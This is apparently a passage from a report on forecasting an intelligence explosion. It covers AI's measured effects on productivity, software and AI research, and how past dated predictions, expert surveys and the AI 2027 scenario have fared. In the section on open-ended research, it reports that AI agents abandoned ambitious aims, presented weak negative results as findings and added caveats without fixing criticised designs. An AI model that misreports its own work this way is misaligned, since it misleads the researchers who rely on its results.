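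The exponents needn't stay constant, either. They could fall when researchers exhaust easy improvements or rise when AI becomes able to do a new part of the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the changing strength of the loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. Improvements amplify one another when the number is above 1 and die away when it is below. The number need not cross 1 at any particular level of AI capability, and it could do so before anyone noticed an acceleration. More spending could also produce rapid progress while the number stays below 1. So neither a high test score nor a steep trend shows that an explosion has begun.

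The infinity in the equation also depends on machines completing the loop in ever shorter times. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If a company needs at least a month to train and test each new model, at most twelve generations fit into a year, however large the improvement in each. Growth could then be faster than exponential and still finite at every date. Ord argues that this possibility is important and neglected, and that economic models have made a true singularity look easier to reach than it is. On his account, dating a singularity would require measuring how quickly the generation time was shrinking, even if λ and φ were known exactly.

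According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, the September 2026 paper states that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That date comes from extending trends in what AI systems can do, so it has the same weaknesses as other dates based on time horizons. It also marks only when the research equation might begin to apply, and what happens afterward depends on returns that researchers have not yet measured. There is even less evidence about timing for the physical economy. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* considered a loop in which AI does all the work of producing the computers it runs on, and found no research that gave a time frame for it.

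## What AI has changed so far in work, output and research

Firms and laboratories have used large language models for about four years, long enough to test the transformative-technology premise by observation. If AI were transforming the economy, output or productivity (output per hour of work) would be growing at rates well outside the historical range. American productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, so a few years at that pace would not be unprecedented. Sustained productivity growth of 5 percent a year would be new, and the explosive growth that Davidson considered is 30 percent a year for the whole economy.

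Research needs a different test because an intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. Naam distinguishes this from a single lasting increase, such as a doubling of researchers' productivity.

### Productivity

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter's figure means little because the rate swings so much. It was 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, and also 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to AP's *US productivity increases 4.9% in third quarter* (2020). In the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it was 10.6 percent.

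Comparisons with a year earlier are steadier, with productivity rising by 1.9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 2.1 percent in the following year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, against 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. AI may account for some of the improvement, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth has not sped up as AI spread, and over the latest year it was slightly below the average since 2019.

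The Business Times considers an AI spending boom the likely cause of the strong figures for 2025. The effect of this spending is different from the effect of using AI, because a new data centre adds to output when builders finish it, even if nobody later finds the AI useful.

The fall in workers' share of economic output is more favourable to the premise. The share reached 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A rising capital share was one of the two tests of an approaching singularity that Nordhaus's data passed. But workers' share had been falling since about 2000, so AI is at most a recent additional cause.

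### Firms and jobs

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. The share using AI in any business function was 18 percent between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). It was just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by the news site TechInformed. The rise was uneven, and the share ranged from 17 to 20 percent between December and early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

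Older figures from the survey are not comparable with newer ones because, until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for a jump in adoption. If the recent pace of about 7 percentage points a year continued, half of American firms would use AI some time in 2030, but nothing suggests that a transformation would begin at that point.

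Counting firms also understates how many people use AI. Large firms adopt it more often than small ones, and the firms that use it employ 32 percent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals, in which about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably use it without their employer having decided to adopt it.

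Neither survey measures how heavily people use AI. Spending records do, and spending is very uneven. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, reports data from Ramp, which sells company credit cards and spending software. In November 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's American business customers paid for Anthropic's Claude. Those customers include many technology companies, so the figure overstates adoption in the economy as a whole. Ramp also found that 1 percent of firms bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so most firms that count as users must spend little.

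The evidence that AI brings benefits is weaker than the evidence that it is being used. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

American labour market totals show no wave of job losses. The Tribune reported that layoffs were little changed in September 2026 and that employers advertised slightly more jobs than in August. These totals could still hide losses in particular groups, such as young people entering occupations where AI is most useful.

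American employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, while output grew strongly. Economists quoted by The Business Times blamed trade and immigration policy for much of the weak hiring, though early automation might produce the same pattern. They also thought firms were hesitating to hire because they did not yet know how many people they would need after investing in AI. If so, expectations about AI could reduce hiring before AI replaced anyone.

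### From written code to finished software

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record every step of their work, so a large effect should be easiest to find in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after a developer has adopted all three kinds of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

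| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review code and prepare releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort. If that figure held for a whole economy, unlimited AI output in half of all work would raise total output by at most 26 percent, with the amount of other work unchanged.

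Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps increased sharply on two of them, Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Either many of the additional apps are poor or customers need time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. Developers also chose when to adopt the AI tools, perhaps at the start of a busy project, so the researchers checked whether such timing explained the results by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

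AI has a smaller effect across all programmers than among those who adopt it. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) summarises research that trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million commits. AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, but this had increased the total volume of code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a single mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the firm, the researchers compared each developer with coworkers in the same month whose use of AI had not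 changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods give average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

The firm set no limits on spending and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. Spending per pull request on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not increase, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss defects that take a long time to appear.

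Human review limits AI companies too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests in public AI research code from 224 organisations. That is a minimum, because much AI use leaves no trace. People typically reviewed these pull requests less often than others, although the gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them.

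### AI research

Most information about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies doing it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls these releases patchy and voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it does none of it fully autonomously.

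A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that letting AI rate AI's work is risky.

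The rapid rise may partly reflect where the scale's thresholds fall. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past that threshold within months. The index also measures AI's share of the work, and research does not necessarily get faster in proportion to that share.

Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered an earlier figure of eight times and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Demirer and colleagues found that 17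 times as many lines produced 1.3 times as many releases, which makes his assumption hard to accept.

Estimates of the pace of progress are more informative. Anthropic judges that its pace has not undergone a sustained doubling, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR estimates a speed-up of about 1.9 times, but the plausible range extends well above and below 2, so the estimate can't settle the disagreement. In Naam's terms, either answer describes a pace that has reached a higher level, but not yet one that keeps rising.

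Anthropic's own assessments deserve some caution. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model sped up internal research in line with current trends, and that METR's tests were consistent with this. But in May METR had found that the company's February report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

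OpenAI claimed in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that take a few days under human direction. Its published success rates support this claim weakly at best. In October, its agents completed only about a third of tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independent researchers Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, 3,000 dollars of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's results as if they were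 conference reviewers, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats to the paper and kept the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

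Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and newer models might do better. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether AI can take over the parts of research that a computer can't score. The claims are much stronger in fields with checkable answers. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

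### A wrong premise or slow adoption

AI's effects so far are real but small compared with a transformation. One explanation is that the premise is wrong, at least for this kind of AI. On this view, some tasks now take very little time and effort, but people still have to do the rest, which limits how fast the work gets done. The best support for this explanation comes from software, where adoption is far ahead of other fields but the gains still shrink before they reach users.

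The other explanation is that adoption lags behind capability, as it did with the electric motor. As a rough calculation, suppose AI caused half of the latest year's 2.1 percent rise in productivity. That is generous, since productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year before these tools existed. Firms that use AI employ about a third of workers, so AI would have raised their productivity by about 3 percent. If every other firm then adopted AI with the same result, productivity across the economy would get a one-time rise of about another 2 percent. Wider adoption would therefore not be enough, and the gain within each firm would have to grow many times over.

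He and colleagues found that gains from AI within a firm can grow. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. But the models improved during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Gains were much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Old systems are common in most industries, which is a good reason to expect delay.

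Several observations would help to tell the explanations apart. If adoption is the problem, firms that have used AI longest should keep pulling ahead of similar firms, and annual productivity growth should rise first in the industries that use it most. If people's remaining tasks are the problem, those gains should level off even as models improve. Repeating Demirer and colleagues' study every year would be especially useful. If commits doubled again while releases were still up by only 30 percent, that would be strong evidence that people's remaining tasks still limit output. A narrowing gap would suggest that AI had begun to review and release software as well.

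The equivalent for research would be repeated estimates of the pace of progress at several companies, adjusted for their spending on staff and computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how companies split their research budgets between people and capital, such as computers. If companies moved money from researchers to computers and progress sped up anyway, AI would be replacing research labour and not just assisting it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test on more papers with newer models, and an accepted paper would remove one of the better reasons to doubt that AI can do research by itself.

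These measures would probably change before national productivity did, but CSET warns that even good indicators may not be enough to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

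## The record of dated predictions and expert surveys

The evidence on growth, computing and AI's effects so far does not establish a date, but people have been predicting dates for more than a century. Enough of those dates have passed to check how well forecasters derive a year from the three premises.

### Dated predictions

The table lists the best-known predictions, including those of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist.

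| Forecaster | Prediction | Method | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Progress resembles "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | Extending the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology and thought | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Judgement | Did not happen |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | An "infinity point" after machines match the whole computer science community | A model in which machines join the research community | Open, with a clock that has not started |
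| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power equal to a brain's in a supercomputer by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030 | Hardware trend and an estimate of the brain's power | Hardware arrived early, without human-level AI |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 nor after 2030 | Mainly the hardware trend | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Hardware trend and an estimate of the brain's power | Open |
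| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, a merging of human and machine intelligence, in 2045 | The same trend with a higher threshold | Open |

Adams's prediction has failed, however it is interpreted. Fisher and Severini explain that he believed human thought progressed as regularly as bodies move under the laws of physics, so he had no reason to expect the doubling to stop. Von Foerster's date for an infinite population, November 2026, has also passed.

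Good's machine didn't arrive by 2000, but he had claimed only that it was more probable than not. Someone who gives an event a 51 percent chance expects to be wrong almost half the time, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. Vinge gave a range of dates because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. His range is cautiously wide, but it has an end, so anyone will be able to check it by 2031.

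Moravec was right about hardware. Supercomputers passed his figure for the brain, ten trillion calculations per second, in the early 2000s, and graphics cards for home computers passed it in the 2010s. Neither event brought a machine with human abilities. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe similar predictions that AI will arrive once computers match some property of the brain. They found that forecasters often failed to show that AI needed no new insights.

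Some predictions are too vague to score. Armstrong and Sotala mention an AI "Omega point" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber placed in 2040, and warn that a reader has to study his paper to learn what would count as one. Even the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person in conversation, has versions that differ in difficulty. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 machines would fool 30 percent of judges in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two hours with each judge. A computer could pass the short version years before the long one, so a prediction that specifies the version, as the bet does, is easier to settle.

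Kurzweil's 2045 prediction is harder to score. He chose the year in which he expected new machine intelligence to exceed all present human intelligence a billionfold, but he could as easily have chosen a millionfold. His own hardware series doubles about every 16 months, and at that pace the lower threshold would arrive about 13 years sooner.

### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember them for being bold or wrong. Armstrong and Sotala instead used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a time for AI to reach roughly human ability.

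Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median expert's date in a group. When someone predicted slightly weaker or stronger AI, he left the date unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common. He also marked each forecaster as an expert, such as an AI researcher or software developer, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

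Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 predictions (34 percent), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39 percent). The rest of the two distributions also looked similar. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had placed AI about as far ahead as the others did.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from research on expert judgement. Experts do well when they repeat a task many times and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so people predicting it have had no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which is fairly predictable because it depends on money and labour, from progress by insight, which is not; mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

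The data are good evidence that expertise added little, but weaker evidence that every forecaster was guessing. Experts who disagree by fifty years can't all be right, but one of them might be, and the database offers no way to identify which. In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, Armstrong added that forecasters very rarely cited one another and that many dates looked like individual guesses. Forecasts are unlikely to improve if the people making them don't criticise each other's work.

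Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes noticed that colleagues who predicted the uploading of human minds into computers tended to expect it at about the time they would turn seventy. If forecasters generally do this, we can learn about their hopes of escaping death from their dates, but very little about technology.

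The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 17 percent would have fallen in that range by chance, so the sample gives hardly any support to the law in this strict form. The sample doesn't rule out a looser version, that people place the event somewhere within their own lifetimes. A thirty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years counts against the strict form but fits the loose one. However, a young forecaster who expects AI soon for good reasons would also fit the loose version, so it is almost impossible to test.

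They also suggested judging a forecast by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model behind the forecast would still hold. Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a catastrophe. Hanson's sequence of growth modes contradicted many plausible beliefs about history, such as the belief that the industrial revolution depended on an accident.

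### Two scores for Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough short-range predictions to have a track record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of those predictions and counted 86 percent as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade predictions from the same book, and they judged closer to half of them correct.

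Much of the gap comes from the wording of the predictions. If a prediction says a device will be common, a generous grader can mark it correct once shops sell the device, and a strict one only when most people own it. Someone grading his own prediction is also likely to read it as he meant it. Getting half right is still respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. But most of them concerned consumer products that depend on cheaper hardware, where Kurzweil's method is strongest, so they are only modest evidence for his date of 2045.

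Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies. They conclude that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than unaided expert judgement. The second conclusion favours Kurzweil's use of models, though it doesn't justify his confidence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveying many people avoids the bias towards bold forecasters. The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues without major disruption. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Each date in the table is the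 year by which the researchers, taken together, gave this a 50 percent chance of happening.

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Years ahead | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

To get these dates, AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the years by which they think the chance will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. In 2023 the average curve reached 50 percent in 2047 but 10 percent as early as 2027, so the respondents as a group had not ruled out a very early date.

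The last column is hard to reconcile with the second. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The two dates should be almost the same, yet in the latest survey they are 56 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain this, because AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not what society adopts. Portfolio describes the reason as uncertain but says differences in definition and wording probably contribute. Changing the wording moved the date about three times as far as eight years of AI progress did.

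Respondents may not represent the field either. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers were also almost two years old when the results came out.

In the surveys, the number of years researchers expect to wait for AI fell by 27 over eight years, which is evidence against the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Every revision has also shortened the estimate. A forecaster who expects to shorten an estimate next year has reason to shorten it now, so a run of revisions like this suggests that researchers react too slowly to new evidence.

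### What the forecasts are about

Most other current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 22 percent thought AGI already existed. Another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the answers show that a date for AGI means little without a definition.

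*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050.

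That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median panellist gives an 80 percent chance. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the panel gives AGI a chance of only about 40 percent by 2050, and its unconditional median would be later. (The arithmetic is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.)

A median also does not show how much the panel disagrees. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. He also reports that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, argued that this summary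 misreports the question.

On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, the median prediction in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question also requires the AI to control a robot that can assemble a model car, which probably explains some of the four-year difference.

Individual leaders of AI companies give earlier dates. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and by October 2026 he was suggesting 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to treat his dates as pure forecasts. Free Press Journal's *'It's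 Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets report different figures for his earlier predictions, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
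| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outdoes top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

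Some of these people would disagree even if asked the same question, but the dates they gave are compatible. AI could replace researchers at one company in 2027 and still be unable to do every physical task until 2042. None of these events is a transformation of society, so anyone who uses one of the dates to forecast the singularity has to add the time between the capability and its effects.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

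The AI Futures Project has openly changed its dates. Its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, depicted AI progressing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75 percent.

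The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, these intervals become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they settled on a somewhat later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

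The 65 percent figure is an average of very different results and depends on how they are combined. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories of predictions gives 75 percent for the same data. The authors also graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but they made their grading easier to check by giving numbers in advance and publishing a spreadsheet of the results.

AI 2027 got its predictions for 2025 roughly right, but this is weak evidence for the takeoff it forecasts. Those predictions mostly extended existing trends, and a forecaster who expected steady growth could have made similar ones. The disputed part of AI 2027 is its claim that AI will speed up its own development until those trends no longer apply.

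The group's dates moved later after publication and then earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 by April. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons for the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, including a faster estimated doubling time for METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. The revision therefore reflects his judgement about the threshold as well as new data.

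Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the second event in the table above, in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

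Their main reason was METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of that speed-up to AI, and they convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound. But the model had given this outcome less than a 4 percent chance, so the model itself may be wrong, in which case the few runs that matched are an unreliable guide. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They agree fairly well, but several use the same data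 from METR and Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmation.

The 1.7 figure is also very uncertain. Converted the same way, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up becomes about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone. At the low end, AI would be contributing no more in November than the model assumes for May. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access, and that the company described the data it redacted as proprietary.

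Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are making an update they should have made earlier, since AI companies had been describing their faster internal pace for months.

### Errors in both directions

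Many recent predictions underestimated AI progress, although sceptics often cite past overestimates as a reason to ignore new predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the past 18 months, including Todd's own for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with results. The table combines some of his figures with Lifland and Kokotajlo's.

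| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | Too low |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Too low |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
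| SWE-bench Verified, a software test | 85% by mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 74.5% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 (forecasting survey) | 81% | Too high |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most but still far too low. The biggest surprise was about major open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize Problems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve one in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it. If the solution is correct, the median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late.

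Superforecasters did worst in Todd's comparison, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The superforecasters' skill may not extend to this kind of question. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days ahead. But 300 days is a small fraction of the time to 2047, the superforecasters' median date for AGI.

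Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record, with four misses among five settled predictions. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its failure rate is probably higher than average. It also counts near misses as misses. Claude was writing about 80 percent of Anthropic's own code by 2026, so Amodei's prediction was late but not absurd for his own company, though much further off for programming in general.

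Most of these errors concern how good AI is or how much money it makes. Forecasts of its wider effects have a different record. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people in the AI industry have been right that AI would improve very fast, but that this doesn't make them right that it will transform the world. This matters for the singularity forecast because a good record on test scores is a reason to trust the next forecast of test scores, but a much weaker reason to trust a forecast of what society will look like.

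### What makes a dated forecast usable

A forecast is useful for making plans only if it defines the event clearly enough that people can tell what it rules out. Lee points out that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its predictions each year and found two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Yet its prediction of "AGI 2027" has no definition, so nobody can grade it reliably. Hassabis has proposed a more definite test, in which an AI trained only on knowledge up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity on its own. The test would be hard to run, but people could agree on whether a system had passed.

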